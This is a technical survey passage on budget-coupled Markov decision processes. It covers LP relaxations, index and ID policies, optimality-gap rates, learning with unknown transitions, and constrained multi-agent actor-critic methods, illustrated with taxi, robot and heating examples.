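Zhang, Hong and Wang (2025), in *ID policy (with reassignment) is asymptotically optimal for heterogeneous weakly-coupled MDPs*, let every agent have its own rewards, costs and transition probabilities. The variables in their LP relaxation are the agents' long-run occupation measures $y_i(s,a)$:

$$R^{\text{rel}}=\max_{y\ge 0}\ \frac1N\sum_{i}\sum_{s,a}y_i(s,a)\,r_i(s,a)$$

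$$\text{subject to}\quad \frac1N\sum_{i}\sum_{s,a}y_i(s,a)\,c_{k,i}(s,a)\le\alpha_k\ \text{ for every } k,$$

$$\sum_{s',a'}P_i(s\mid s',a')\,y_i(s',a')=\sum_a y_i(s,a),\qquad \sum_{s,a}y_i(s,a)=1.$$

No policy that keeps within the limits at every step can earn more than $R^{\text{rel}}$, even if each agent's action depends on the states of all the others. The long-run frequencies with which each agent takes each action in each state form a feasible solution to the programme. They satisfy the budget constraint because a total cost that never exceeds $\alpha_k N$ doesn't exceed it on average, and they satisfy the balance condition because each agent enters every state as often as it leaves. The objective value of this solution is the policy's reward, so the programme's maximum, $R^{\text{rel}}$, is at least as high.

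The number of variables grows linearly with $N$, so the programme is solvable in polynomial time. Identical agents can share one set of variables. Dividing $y_i(s,a)$ by its sum over actions in state $s$ gives agent $i$ its own policy, as in a single constrained MDP.

*Asymptotically Optimal Policies for Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Goldsztajn and Avrachenkov, 2024) gives an example with electric taxis. Each taxi has a battery level from 0 to 7, and at every step a dispatcher sends it to the airport, the city centre or a charger. At most 70% of the fleet can charge at once, and at least 10% must be at the airport. In the linear programme's solution, taxis charge at levels 0 to 5 and work in the city centre at level 6. A taxi spends 10% of its time at the airport with a full battery and 21% in the city centre with a full battery, so the policy sends a fully charged taxi to the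 airport with probability 0.32.

If 100 taxis follow this policy independently, ten of them go to the airport on average. But in about 45% of steps fewer than ten go, and the dispatcher has to overrule some of the taxis that chose not to.

### How many agents have to give way

The central limit theorem gives the size of the correction. If every agent follows its own policy and has settled into its long-run distribution, the agents' costs at a given step are independent. If each cost also lies between 0 and $c_{\max}$, the standard deviation of the total is at most $c_{\max}\sqrt N/2$. The average total is within the budget, so a typical overrun is at most of order $\sqrt N$, and a planner can remove it by overruling about $\sqrt N$ agents. Each overruled agent loses a bounded amount of reward, so the team's loss is of order $\sqrt N$, or $1/\sqrt N$ per agent.

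For instance, suppose $N$ robots each have a room that is dirty with probability 0.5 at every step, whatever the robot did before. Cleaning a dirty room earns 1 and uses one unit of charge, and the budget is $N/2$ units per step. In the linear programme's solution, every robot cleans whenever its room is dirty, earning 0.5 per step on average. The number of dirty rooms has a standard deviation of $\sqrt N/2$, so on average there are about $0.2\sqrt N$ dirty rooms per step that the budget is too small to clean. With 100 robots, the lost reward is about 2 per step, or 0.02 per robot. With 10,000 robots, it is about 20 per step, or 0.002 per robot.

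This loss is relative to the LP bound. Cleaning as many dirty rooms as the budget allows is the best the robots can do, so the true optimality gap in this example is zero.

The calculation also covers only one step. In most problems, an overruled agent moves to a different state than it would have reached under its own policy, which changes how much of the budget it uses later. These changes can build up, so it matters which agents the planner overrules.

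### Index rules

Most of the early work concerns restless bandits, a special case in which every agent has two actions, active and passive, and the number of active agents is limited. "Restless" means that agents can change state even when passive. In 1988 Peter Whittle proposed ranking agents by an index. Suppose each activation reduces an agent's reward by a fixed penalty. The Whittle index of a state is the penalty at which activating the agent there is as good as leaving it passive. At each step, the planner activates the agents with the highest indices until it reaches the limit, much as greedy allocation picks the best units first. In the example above, a dirty room has an index of 1 and a clean room has an index of 0.

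The index is well defined only if the problem is indexable, meaning that once the price is high enough for the agent to stop activating in a state, the agent does not resume there at any higher price. Whittle conjectured that the index rule is asymptotically optimal for indexable problems, that is, that the gap per agent vanishes as $N$ grows. Weber and Weiss gave a counterexample in 1990, as Zhang and Frazier (2022) recount in *Near-optimality for infinite-horizon restless bandits with many arms*.

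Weber and Weiss also proved that the rule is asymptotically optimal for identical agents under a further condition, the global attractor property. In a large team, the share of agents in each state changes almost deterministically. The property requires these shares to converge to the LP solution's distribution from every starting point. Under some index rules, the shares cycle forever instead. Goldsztajn and Avrachenkov simulated a three-state problem in which the index rule's reward stays below the LP bound of 0.1238 per agent as the team grows, while other policies approach the bound.

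Verloop (2016), in *Asymptotically optimal priority policies for indexable and nonindexable restless bandits*, removed the need for indexability by ranking states according to the LP solution. States where the solution always activates an agent rank first, and states where it never activates one rank last. These LP-priority rules still need the attractor property, which Verloop notes researchers often check only numerically. The property also isn't enough for every objective. Ghosh, Nagaraj and colleagues (2022), in *Indexability is Not Enough for Whittle*, constructed problems with identical, indexable agents and an objective other than the long-run average. The Whittle index stays suboptimal in these problems for any number of agents, even though the shares converged in their simulations.

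### A fixed order for agents that all differ

When all agents differ, there are no shares to track, because even agents in the same state behave differently. Zhang and colleagues' ID policy instead gives every agent a permanent number. At each step, each agent draws an action from its own LP policy. The planner goes through the agents in numerical order and approves their actions until the next one would break a limit. All remaining agents take an action that uses none of the budget.

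Because the order is fixed, the agents at the front almost always follow their own policies, so they settle into their long-run distributions and their total use of the budget becomes predictable. Suppose the planner could ignore the last $\sqrt N$ agents. If they use a normal share of the budget, this would free an amount of order $\sqrt N$, enough to cover the random fluctuations of everyone else. Zhang and colleagues show that all but about $\sqrt N$ agents in a front group of this kind can follow their own policies, and that the group rarely shrinks.

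This would fail if the last agents in the order used almost nothing, because ignoring them would free almost nothing. Before the start, the planner therefore reorders the agents so that heavy users are spread along the line. With a single budget of 1.5 units per agent and costs of up to 3, for example, it can ensure that every group of six includes an agent that uses at least 0.25 units on average. (It skips this step for any budget of which the LP solution uses less than half.)

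To show that disturbances do not build up, the proof tracks a measure $h$ of how far the team is from its long-run behaviour. Comparing agents one by one would not work. An agent is always in one particular state and never in a distribution over states, so even a settled team would seem far off. Zhang and colleagues compare totals instead: the reward and costs that the current states predict, now and at every later step, against their long-run values. If the agents follow their own policies, then

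$$\mathbb{E}[h_{t+1}]\le\gamma\,h_t+C\sqrt N$$

for some $\gamma<1$. Old deviations shrink by a constant factor while each step adds new noise of order $\sqrt N$, so in the long run $h$ averages at most $C\sqrt N/(1-\gamma)$. Dividing by $N$ gives an optimality gap of order $1/\sqrt N$ per agent.

The theorem requires each agent, under its own policy, to forget its starting state at a rate that doesn't fall towards zero as the team grows, and not to move in a fixed cycle. Goldsztajn and Avrachenkov give an example in which the second condition fails. Exactly half the team must be active at each step, and an agent can earn 1 at every step by alternating between being passive in state 0 and active in state 1. If half the agents start in each state, the team earns 1 per agent, which equals the LP bound. If all agents start in state 0, half have to be active there, earn nothing and move to state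 2. They return to state 0 while the other half earn their second reward, so all agents are in state 0 again and the cycle repeats. The ID policy, the Whittle index and the LP-priority rule all earn 0.5 per agent forever.

Goldsztajn and Avrachenkov's own policy approaches a reward of 1. It finds the largest part of the team whose states already match the LP distribution and keeps those agents on the LP policy. The other agents act partly at random, which breaks the cycle, and they gradually join the matching part. Yan (2024) independently developed a similar method, "align and steer", in *An Optimal-Control Approach to Infinite-Horizon Restless Bandits*. Both papers prove that the gap vanishes for identical agents, but neither proves how fast it does so.

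### Solving the programme again

The methods above solve the linear programme once. A planner can instead solve a new one at every step, starting from the agents' current states and looking a fixed number of steps ahead. It carries out only the first step of each solution, rounded to whole numbers of agents.

*Reoptimization Nearly Solves Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Gast, Gaujal and Yan, 2022) proves a gap of order $T^2/\sqrt N$ for identical agents that act for $T$ steps, or $T/\sqrt N$ if the agents forget their starting states. These bounds grow with $T$, so they don't cover an endless run. For restless bandits that all differ and run forever, *Model Predictive Control is almost Optimal for Heterogeneous Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (Narasimha and Gast, 2025) proves a gap of order $1/\sqrt N$ if the agents forget their starting states while passive and the look-ahead is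 long enough. With a look-ahead of one step, the method reduces to an LP-priority rule and has all the same problems, but a look-ahead of five steps was enough to beat the ID policy in every simulation in the paper.

The drawback is computation, since the planner has to solve a linear programme for the whole team at every step. The theory is also less complete when there are several budgets. According to *Achieving an O(1/N) Optimality Gap in Average-Reward Weakly-Coupled MDPs*, the guarantee then depends on the conjecture that the necessary look-ahead does not grow with $N$.

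### When the loss can be smaller

The $1/\sqrt N$ rate comes from random fluctuations, which do not always reduce the average reward. If $D$ rooms are dirty and the budget is $B$, the robots clean $\min(D,B)$ rooms. With $B=N/2$, this number stops increasing once $D$ reaches its average. Having fewer dirty rooms than average lowers the reward, but having more does not raise it, so fluctuations reduce the average reward.

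With a budget of $0.4N$ instead, the LP solution cleans each dirty room with probability 0.8. There are nearly always more dirty rooms than the robots can clean, so the planner can use the budget exactly by cleaning slightly more or less than 80% of them. With 100 robots, the expected shortfall from the LP bound is 0.0004 per robot, about a fiftieth of the shortfall with a budget of $N/2$. It falls exponentially as the team grows, because a shortfall occurs only when fewer than $0.4N$ rooms are dirty, and that threshold is more standard deviations below the average for larger teams.

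A state is neutral if the LP solution sometimes activates an agent in it and sometimes doesn't. *Achieving Exponential Asymptotic Optimality in Average-Reward Restless Bandits without Global Attractor Assumption* (Hong, Xie and colleagues, 2024) calls a restless bandit non-degenerate if its LP solution has exactly one neutral state. The agents in that state serve as a buffer. As long as the buffer lasts, the team's reward and its expected next distribution are linear functions of its current distribution, so positive and negative deviations cancel in expectation. In the taxi fleet, the buffer is the taxis with a full battery. On average there are 31 of them out of 100, and the dispatcher can send exactly ten to the airport. With a budget of $N/2$, the robots have no neutral state.

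Using the buffer also affects the team's next distribution, because agents in the neutral state move on differently depending on whether the planner activates them. If the team's distribution is off by $v$, it will be off by $v\Phi$ on average one step later, where $\Phi$ is a matrix computed from the LP solution and the transition probabilities. Local stability means that all eigenvalues of $\Phi$ have absolute value below 1, so deviations die out. A surplus of 10 agents might then shrink to 5 and then 2.5, whereas in an unstable problem it might grow to 12 and then 14.4, until the buffer runs out. For a broad class of unstable bandits, Hong and colleagues prove that every policy stays at least order $1/\sqrt N$ below the LP bound. Comparing policies with the LP bound cannot show whether the best policy does any better than the known ones in these problems.

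Local stability only helps once the team is near the LP distribution. The two-set policy of Hong and colleagues gets it there without the global attractor property:

1. The planner finds a set of agents, as large as possible, whose distribution is close to the LP solution. These agents follow the LP-priority rule, with the neutral state as the buffer.
2. Some of the other agents follow their individual LP policies, which moves their distribution towards the right one.
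3. The remaining agents take whatever actions make the total equal to the limit.

Over time the first set absorbs the others, after which it contains the whole team at almost every step. For identical restless bandits that are non-degenerate, locally stable and free of fixed cycles, the gap is at most of order $e^{-CN}$ for some constant $C>0$.

In September 2026, *Achieving an O(1/N) Optimality Gap in Average-Reward Weakly-Coupled MDPs* extended the method to identical agents with more than two actions and several budgets. A single ranking of states cannot balance several budgets at once, so the paper replaces it with a system of linear equations. For the team's current distribution, the equations give the number of agents that should take each action in each state. The solution uses only actions that the LP solution uses, and it exhausts the same budgets. Non-degeneracy now means that the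 equations are linearly independent, which guarantees a solution for every distribution. The numbers are rarely whole, so the planner rounds them down for every action that may consume a budget. Rounding changes the actions of at most a fixed number of agents, regardless of team size, and leaves a gap of order $1/N$.

| Agents | Policy | Gap to LP bound | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical restless bandits | Whittle index | Vanishes, without a stated rate | Indexable, global attractor |
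| Identical restless bandits | Two-set | $e^{-CN}$ | No fixed cycle, non-degenerate, locally stable |
| Identical, several budgets | Two-set, with linear equations | $1/N$ | No fixed cycle, non-degenerate, locally stable |
| All different, several budgets | ID | $1/\sqrt N$ | No fixed cycle, starting states forgotten at a uniform rate |
| All different restless bandits | Re-solving | $1/\sqrt N$ | Starting states forgotten while passive, long enough look-ahead |

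### A team of five

These rates describe how the gap shrinks as $N$ grows, but its size also depends on constants that may be very large, especially if agents' starting states have long-lasting effects. The rounding error in the $1/N$ result is one of the few parts with an explicit bound, $2\,r_{\max}|S|(|A|-1)/N$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in absolute value. For cleaning robots with five states and four actions, this is $30\,r_{\max}/N$. With 1,000 robots, the bound is 3% of $r_{\max}$. With five robots, it is six times $r_{\max}$, which is useless because two policies can never differ by more than $2\,r_{\max}$ per robot.

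A small team may never use the priority rule, which is the better part of the policy. Hong and colleagues derive a threshold for how close a set of agents must be to the LP distribution before the set can follow the rule. For the robots with a budget of $0.4N$, no set of fewer than ten robots can meet this threshold, so a team of five would never follow the rule.

In small teams, the best possible performance can also be well below the LP bound, as it was for the two robots on one cable. With five robots and a budget of two units, the bound is 2 cleaned rooms per step, but the best the robots can do is 1.78, 11% less, because sometimes fewer than two rooms are dirty.

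Simulations give a better idea of when a team is large enough. In one of Goldsztajn and Avrachenkov's three-state problems, four policies, including the ID policy, came within 3% of the LP bound with 200 agents and within 1% with 2,000. This is roughly what a $1/\sqrt N$ rate predicts. At that rate, a 3% gap with 200 agents corresponds to about 19% with five. But five robots whose rooms are either clean or dirty have only 32 joint states, so a planner can solve their joint problem exactly.

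## How much data is needed when budget-coupled agents must learn their environments?

The ID policy and the two-set policy both start from a linear programme that contains every agent's transition probabilities. If these are unknown, a learner has to estimate them, and errors lead to a worse plan. How much data it needs depends largely on where the data come from. A simulator can return samples of any situation without using the team's budget. Agents that learn by acting have to reach the situation first, and each trial may use budget that another agent needs.

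### Planning as if the estimates were true

Wu and colleagues analyse the case with a simulator, or more exactly a generative model of each agent. For every agent $i$, state $s$ and action $a$, the learner draws $n$ samples of the next state and uses the observed frequencies as its estimate:

$$\hat P_i(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{\text{number of samples that end in }s'}{n}.$$

In the plug-in approach, the planner puts these estimates into the linear programme as if they were exact and builds the ID policy from the solution. The approach assumes that the rewards and costs are known, so the planner can still check the agents' actual use against the budget before it approves their actions. Errors in the estimates can therefore lower the team's reward, but they cannot make the team exceed a limit.

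Let $R^*$ be the best achievable long-run reward per agent and $R(\hat\Pi)$ the reward of the learned policy. Wu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\eta$,

$$R^*-R(\hat\Pi)\ \le\ \min\Big\{C_1\sqrt{S+\log(SAN/\eta)}\;\frac{N}{\sqrt n},\ r_{\max}\Big\}+\frac{C_2}{\sqrt N},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ do not depend on $N$ or $n$. The first term is the learning error, which more data can reduce. The second is the optimality gap of the ID policy itself, which would remain even if the estimates were perfect.

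To bring the learning error down to $\varepsilon$, the learner needs

$$n\ \approx\ C_1^2\,\big(S+\log(SAN/\eta)\big)\,\frac{N^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples per state-action pair. There are $NSA$ such pairs, so for a fixed $\varepsilon$ the total grows as $N^3$, apart from a logarithmic factor. Doubling the team then requires about eight times as much data. If the team were one large MDP, doubling it would square the number of state-action pairs, from about $10^{13}$ for ten cleaning robots to $10^{26}$ for twenty.

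Setting the target $\varepsilon$ much below $1/\sqrt N$ gains little, because the second term then dominates. For the two terms to shrink together, $\varepsilon$ must be proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, which raises the total to order $N^4$.

The constants are also large. The learning term is no better than the trivial bound $r_{\max}$ until the estimates reach a minimum accuracy specified in the proof. For ten robots with five states and four actions each, and a confidence of 95%, reaching that accuracy takes about 500,000 samples per state-action pair, or 100 million in total, even if the robots' starting states stop mattering after a single step. Still, a learner that ignored the team's structure would need about 100,000 times as many samples just to try every entry of the joint table once.

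### Why the error grows with the team

The proof builds on the one for the ID policy, which tracks how far the team is from its long-run behaviour. Let $v_t$ be a version of that measure scaled so that it stays below a constant $L$ for any team size. With the true transition probabilities, $v_t$ shrinks by a constant factor at each step, apart from noise of order $1/\sqrt N$. Suppose the estimated probabilities for each agent differ from the true ones by at most $\delta$, adding up the absolute differences over all next states. The errors of $N$ agents can add up to $N\delta$ in the joint transition probabilities, so switching from one model to the other changes the expected value of $v_{t+1}$ by at most $LN\delta$:

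$$\mathbb{E}[v_{t+1}]\ \le\ \gamma v_t+\frac{C}{\sqrt N}+LN\delta .$$

In the long run, $v$ therefore averages at most $(C/\sqrt N+LN\delta)/(1-\gamma)$. The reward loss is at most a constant times this average, plus another term of order $1/\sqrt N$. Since $\delta$ falls as $1/\sqrt n$, this bound gives both terms of the theorem.

Wu and colleagues use this argument twice. They first run the ID policy built from the true probabilities in the estimated model, where it earns almost as much as the true LP bound, so the estimated LP bound cannot be much lower than the true one. They then run the learned policy in the true environment, where it earns almost as much as the estimated bound. The usual proof for a plug-in method would instead require bounding the joint value function, which is hard for $N$ agents under a complicated policy.

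The theorem requires that, under every possible policy, each agent's state distribution comes within a total variation distance of 1/4 of its long-run distribution within $\tau$ steps, whatever its starting state. The same $\tau$ must work for all agents and team sizes, though the learner does not have to know it. This condition rules out some ordinary problems. For example, if a taxi keeps its charge while parked, a policy of always parking violates the condition because the charge never changes from its starting level, even though no sensible planner would choose that policy.

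### Learning in small blocks

When restless bandits are identical, one agent's samples can be used for all of them, so the total is $SAn$ instead of $NSAn$. Wu and colleagues use the two-set policy in this setting and replace the second term of the bound with one of order $e^{-CN}$ for teams above a minimum size. They assume mixing only under the best single-agent policy, but they also assume that the problem is non-degenerate and locally stable, and that each action the LP solution never uses in a state is strictly worse there than the alternative.

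Under these conditions, if the estimation errors are small, the estimated programme has the same neutral state as the true one and gives the same action in every other state. Only the probability of activating an agent in the neutral state changes, by an amount proportional to the error.

The learning error still contains the factor $N/\sqrt n$, so with $n$ proportional to $N^2$ the bound does not improve as the team grows. Wu and colleagues get around this by dividing the agents into blocks of $M$ agents, each with a proportional share of the budget, and running the learned policy separately in each block. The loss per agent is then at most

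$$C_3\sqrt{S+\log(SA/\eta)}\;\frac{M}{\sqrt n}+C_4e^{-C_5M}.$$

Larger blocks increase the first term in proportion to $M$ but shrink the second exponentially, so the best block size grows only logarithmically. When $n$ is proportional to $N^2$, the bound falls to order $1/N$ up to logarithmic factors.

For a fixed target $\varepsilon$, a block size of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ is enough, and $n$ must then be of order $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$, regardless of team size. A hundred thousand identical robots need no more samples than a thousand, as long as the blocks are above the minimum size. A planner for the whole team could always imitate the blocks, so the factor $N^2$ in the unblocked result probably comes from the proof method rather than the difficulty of learning.

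### What a trial costs the other agents

Suppose two robots share one unit of charge per step and learn by acting. Robot 1 always earns 5 with the unit. Robot 2 has a new brush that works with probability 0.3, and it earns 10 with the unit if the brush works and nothing otherwise. One trial shows whether the brush works. The trial earns 3 on average, which is 2 less than robot 1 would have earned with the same unit. If the brush works, the team can earn 5 more at every later step, an expected gain of 1.5 per step, so the trial is worthwhile only if at least two steps remain after it. If robot 2 had its own charge, it could try the brush without any loss to the team.

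De Nijs (2019), in *Resource-constrained Multi-agent Markov Decision Processes*, describes a trade-off that couples the agents, in which a scarce resource can go either to an uncertain agent that would learn from it or to another that will almost certainly turn it into reward. The budget also limits how fast a team can learn. If ten robots have new brushes and share one unit of the resource per step, testing all the brushes takes ten steps, and no other robot can clean during that time.

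A multiplier can decentralise part of this decision. With the multiplier at 5 per unit of charge, robot 2 can work out for itself that the trial loses 2 now and gains 1.5 per step later if the multiplier stays the same. But the multiplier can change as the agents learn, because a unit of charge becomes more valuable to the team if the brush works.

### Regret against which policy?

Researchers usually use regret to measure how well an agent learns while acting. For restless bandits, the results depend heavily on which policy they compare the learner with. The earlier example of two robots with only enough charge to clean one room illustrates the difference this choice makes.

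| Policy used for comparison | Expected reward per round |
|---|---|
| Always give the charge to the same robot | 5 |
| Best policy that never exceeds the limit | 7.5 |
| Best policy that meets the limit on average | 10 |

Early papers from 2011 and 2012 studied weak regret, which compares the learner with a simple policy such as the one in the first row. Low weak regret is a modest achievement, because a learner that matches this policy has no weak regret but loses 2.5 per round compared with the best policy.

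*Markovian restless bandits and index policies*, a 2026 review, credits Ortner and colleagues with a more general regret bound of order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps. They measure regret against a stronger policy, but Wu and colleagues note that the method takes exponential computing time. Later work avoided this by restricting the problem. One method from 2020 handles only agents whose state moves up or down one level at a time, and another from 2022 is compared with a particular index policy instead of the best policy.

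Some recent papers use the relaxed problem, as in the last row. *Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels* (2025) does so because the optimal policy is impractical to compute. It allows the transition probabilities to change over time, so the learner estimates them from a window of recent data, which must be long enough to contain sufficient samples but short enough to exclude outdated ones. *Non-Stationary Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Provable Guarantee* (2025) also divides time into windows and widens its confidence regions by an allowance $\eta$. Over $T$ steps and $N$ agents, the allowance alone adds $TN\eta$ to one part of the regret bound, so even slow changes loosen the bound considerably when the team is large.

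A bound for the relaxed problem leaves out the reward the team loses when the limit must hold at every step. In August 2026, *Online Scheduling for Throughput Maximization of Time-varying Markovian Channels with Unknown Statistics* measured regret against the optimal policy instead. A base station learns over repeated episodes which of $N$ channels to use. The regret bound adds further terms to those from the relaxed problem. In simulations, within a few episodes the learner matched the same scheduling rule with known probabilities.

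None of these results gives the sample complexity of a general weakly coupled MDP. Wu and colleagues list computationally efficient online learning for such problems as future work.

### Learning what type each agent is

Learning becomes much easier if each agent belongs to one of a few known types. De Nijs assumes that the planner knows each type's transition probabilities, rewards and share of the agents, but not any particular agent's type. The planner uses these shares as its initial belief about each agent's type and updates that belief by Bayes' rule as it observes the agent's state changes.

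The first of de Nijs's two methods extends posterior sampling, in which a learner repeatedly draws a model from its current belief, follows the best policy for that model for a while, and updates the belief. For a team under joint limits, the planner first uses column generation to find a mix of policies for each type that meets the limits on expected use. In each episode, it then draws a type for every agent and a policy from that type's mix.

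The limits hold on average once the planner has identified every agent's type, but not necessarily before. Suppose 100 houses share a power line. Half are well insulated and need heat in 20% of steps, while the other half are leaky and need it in 60%. The plan heats the insulated houses whenever they need it and the leaky ones two thirds of the times they need it, for an expected use of $50\times0.2+50\times0.4=30$ units per step. In the first episode, the planner assigns each house a type by coin toss. Half the leaky houses then get heat whenever they need it, while half the insulated ones get it only two thirds of the times they need it. The expected use is 33.3 units per step, 11% over the plan.

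If the assumed proportions of the types are wrong, or the team is too small to match them closely, de Nijs suggests replanning in every episode for the types just drawn. This still does not guarantee that the agents stay within the limits while learning. De Nijs writes that the method inherits logarithmic regret from single-agent posterior sampling, but gives no separate proof for agents under joint limits.

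Posterior sampling also never tries an action that isn't part of the best policy for some type, even if that action would reveal the agent's type at once. De Nijs's second method, bounded-regret belief-space planning, can choose such actions because it includes the belief in the state. The number of possible beliefs grows exponentially with the horizon, so the planner stops branching when further learning is worth little. If $b_j$ is the probability of type $j$ and $V_j(\pi)$ the value of policy $\pi$ for that type, then committing to the best policy for type $i$, $\pi_i$, has an expected regret of

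$$\sum_j b_j\big(V_j(\pi_j)-V_j(\pi_i)\big).$$

For example, a planner may hold a 95% belief that an agent is of the first of two types. If using that type's policy loses 10 when the agent is really of the second type, the expected regret is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The planner commits to one type's policy when the expected regret is low enough, and it allows more regret at beliefs it is unlikely to reach.

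After the planner commits, the agent follows a fixed policy, so its expected reward and resource use are easy to calculate exactly. Column generation can then combine the agents' learning plans under the shared limits. Unlike posterior sampling, this method counts the resources that agents use while their types are still uncertain, so the limits on expected use hold from the first step if the assumed shares are correct, although any single run can still exceed them.

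De Nijs tested both methods on a system that recommends sights to tourists in Melbourne, using visitor types and movements estimated from photo metadata. Each sight had limited capacity. With 50 visitors, three types and five sights, posterior sampling was nearly optimal when the system recommended one sight at a time, and it took a fraction of the other methods' computing time. When the system could offer two alternatives, posterior sampling lost more reward, while the belief-space method remained essentially optimal. In a simulation with 5,000 visitors and ten sights, the belief-space method computed a plan within an hour, and the plan moved people from two crowded sights to a quieter one.

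### When running out ends the episode

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL*, by Chen, Hu and colleagues (2020), does not assume types. In a factored MDP, the state has several parts, and each part's next value depends on only a few of the others. Budget-coupled agents are an extreme case, because no agent's state affects another's.

The learner is optimistic: it adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has rarely tried. In a factored MDP, it can calculate the bonus for each part separately and add the bonuses up. For $N$ agents with $S$ states and $A$ actions each, the regret in average reward per agent over $T$ steps is of order

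$$\sqrt{N H S A\,T}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the length of an episode. Without the structure, $NSA$ becomes $(SA)^N$. For ten cleaning robots, the square root of this factor is about 14 with the structure and 3.2 million without it. However, the algorithm still plans by going through every joint state, so it saves data but not computing time.

This bound doesn't include a budget. Chen, Hu and colleagues add one for a single learner by ending the episode after $H$ steps, or earlier if any total cost exceeds its budget. The next episode starts with a full budget, as when a robot recharges overnight, so the learner loses at most the rest of one episode when a trial fails.

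As in a budgeted MDP, the learner has to treat the remaining budget as part of the state. With two resources of 100 units each, this multiplies the number of states by about 10,000 and a standard regret bound by 100. But the remaining budget does not affect how much an action costs. A robot that learns the cost of fast cleaning with a full battery can use the same estimate when the battery is nearly empty. With $d$ resources and budgets of at most $B$ units, this reduces the regret to order

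$$\sqrt{dHSAT\,\big(\log(SAT)+d\log B\big)}.$$

The bound now depends on the budget's size only through a logarithm. Computing time still grows polynomially with $B$ and exponentially with $d$. If a team is treated as one learner, $S$ and $A$ in this theorem are the numbers of joint states and joint actions, so the bound is again exponential in the number of agents.

### Training one policy for a thousand agents

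Meta-learning methods handle much larger teams by training one neural-network policy on many different agents and budgets, so it can control agents it was not trained on. Two papers use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps.

In *Solving Truly Massive Budgeted Monotonic POMDPs with Oracle-Guided Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Vora, Grussing and Ornik (2024) plan maintenance for a building with 1,000 components, such as boilers and lights. Each component wears out at random, and the planner learns its exact condition only by paying for an inspection. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, estimates how long each component will last with a given budget, and the planner divides the total budget according to these estimates. A policy trained with PPO then determines when to inspect each component, and a policy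 computed from the known transition probabilities determines when to repair it.

Over 100 steps, components lasted 22.0 steps on average, compared with 16.4 when the budget was divided in proportion to replacement cost over expected lifetime. The precomputed repair policy was essential, because when PPO also had to learn repairs, it stayed within the budget by never repairing anything.

*Capacity-Aware Planning and Scheduling in Budget-Constrained Multi-Agent MDPs* adds a limit on simultaneous repairs. It divides the robots into as many groups as there are technicians, mixing robots that wear out at different rates, and gives each group a share of the repair budget. One PPO policy, trained on many groups, then chooses which robot in each group to repair. The aim is to delay the first failure in the team. These are the reported average times to failure, in steps out of 100:

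| Robots, technicians | Mixed groups with PPO | Random groups with PPO | Auction for repairs | PPO without groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 3 | 80.4 | 72.3 | 33.5 | 33.8 |
| 100, 30 | 80.8 | 37.7 | 8.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000, 300 | 35.0 | 32.6 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

The repair counts cast doubt on the comparison with the ungrouped methods. With 100 robots, the mixed groups reportedly lasted 80.8 steps with an average of 28.8 repairs, so at least 71 robots would have gone without any repair. That seems implausible, because a new robot typically loses tens of its 100 condition points in one step, and the auction made 249 repairs in only 8.3 steps. A count of 28.8 would make sense for a single group of three or four robots, whose share of the budget is about 33 repairs. If the survival times are also averages over groups, they overstate how long the whole team lasts, because the team fails as soon as its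 first group does.

Neither paper proves a bound on the optimality gap or on the data needed for training. The only theorem in *Capacity-Aware Planning and Scheduling* concerns how similar the groups are. It assumes that differences between robots are normally distributed, but in the experiments they are not. Both methods train in simulators built from known wear rates, so training uses none of the real repair budget.

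## How do agents in one shared environment learn under constraints?

Even with the multiplier fixed, robots carrying a table together have one joint problem to solve. Most algorithms for this case use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the learner has access to the whole state and every agent's action. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations.

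Most of these algorithms are also actor-critic methods. The actor is a neural network that represents a policy, and a critic is a network that estimates how much reward or cost the policy will produce from a given state.

### Fast policies and slow multipliers

Diddigi, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended actor-critic learning to cooperative teams with constraints on the joint behaviour. In terms of reward $r$ and cost $c$, their actor with parameters $\theta$ changes after each step as follows:

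$$e_t=r_t-\lambda c_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha_t\,e_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

Here $V$ is a critic for reward and cost combined at the current multiplier $\lambda$. If the step turns out better than $V$ predicted, $e_t$ is positive and the update makes the chosen action more likely. A separate critic $V_c$ estimates future cost alone, and the usual multiplier update uses this estimate. With several constraints, each has its own cost critic and multiplier.

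The multiplier has to change more slowly than the policy, so its step size $\beta_t$ is smaller than $\alpha_t$. Whether $\lambda$ should rise or fall depends on the cost of the best policy at the current $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ moved as fast as the policy, it would keep rising in response to costs that the policy was already reducing. Diddigi and colleagues rely on a general theory of learning at two speeds and do not prove convergence for neural networks. They also take the policy at the final multiplier as the solution, although such a policy can still exceed the limit, as in the coin example.

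The method comes in three versions. In the joint version, one actor chooses the whole team's actions, which is impractical for large teams. In the independent version, every agent has its own actor, critics and multipliers, but its experience becomes outdated as the others change their policies. The centralised version has shared critics and a separate actor for each agent.

Diddigi and colleagues tested all three with two agents. In a grid of 16 cells, the agents had to reach a target quickly while rarely entering the same cell. In a navigation task, they had to approach landmarks without colliding. The limit in this table is an average of 0.1 shared cells or collisions per episode:

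| Version | Grid: steps | Grid: shared cells | Navigation: distance cost | Navigation: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 2.41 | 0.092 | 18.6 | 0.044 |
| Independent | 1.81 | 0.127 | 22.9 | 0.034 |
| Centralised | 2.15 | 0.064 | 17.9 | 0.132 |

The independent version exceeded the limit in the grid by about a quarter, and the centralised version exceeded it in navigation by about a third. The navigation figures come from a single training run, so they are weak evidence of which version is better. With a looser limit of 0.5 in the grid, the independent and centralised versions both needed 1.56 steps on average, the fewest possible if the step into the target does not count. The joint version still needed 2.18, even though its actor can represent every policy that the others can.

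The agents in the grid also learned where to use the overlap that the limit allows. From one corner, they took separate routes of equal length to the target. From another corner, where a separate route would have required a detour, both took the same short route.

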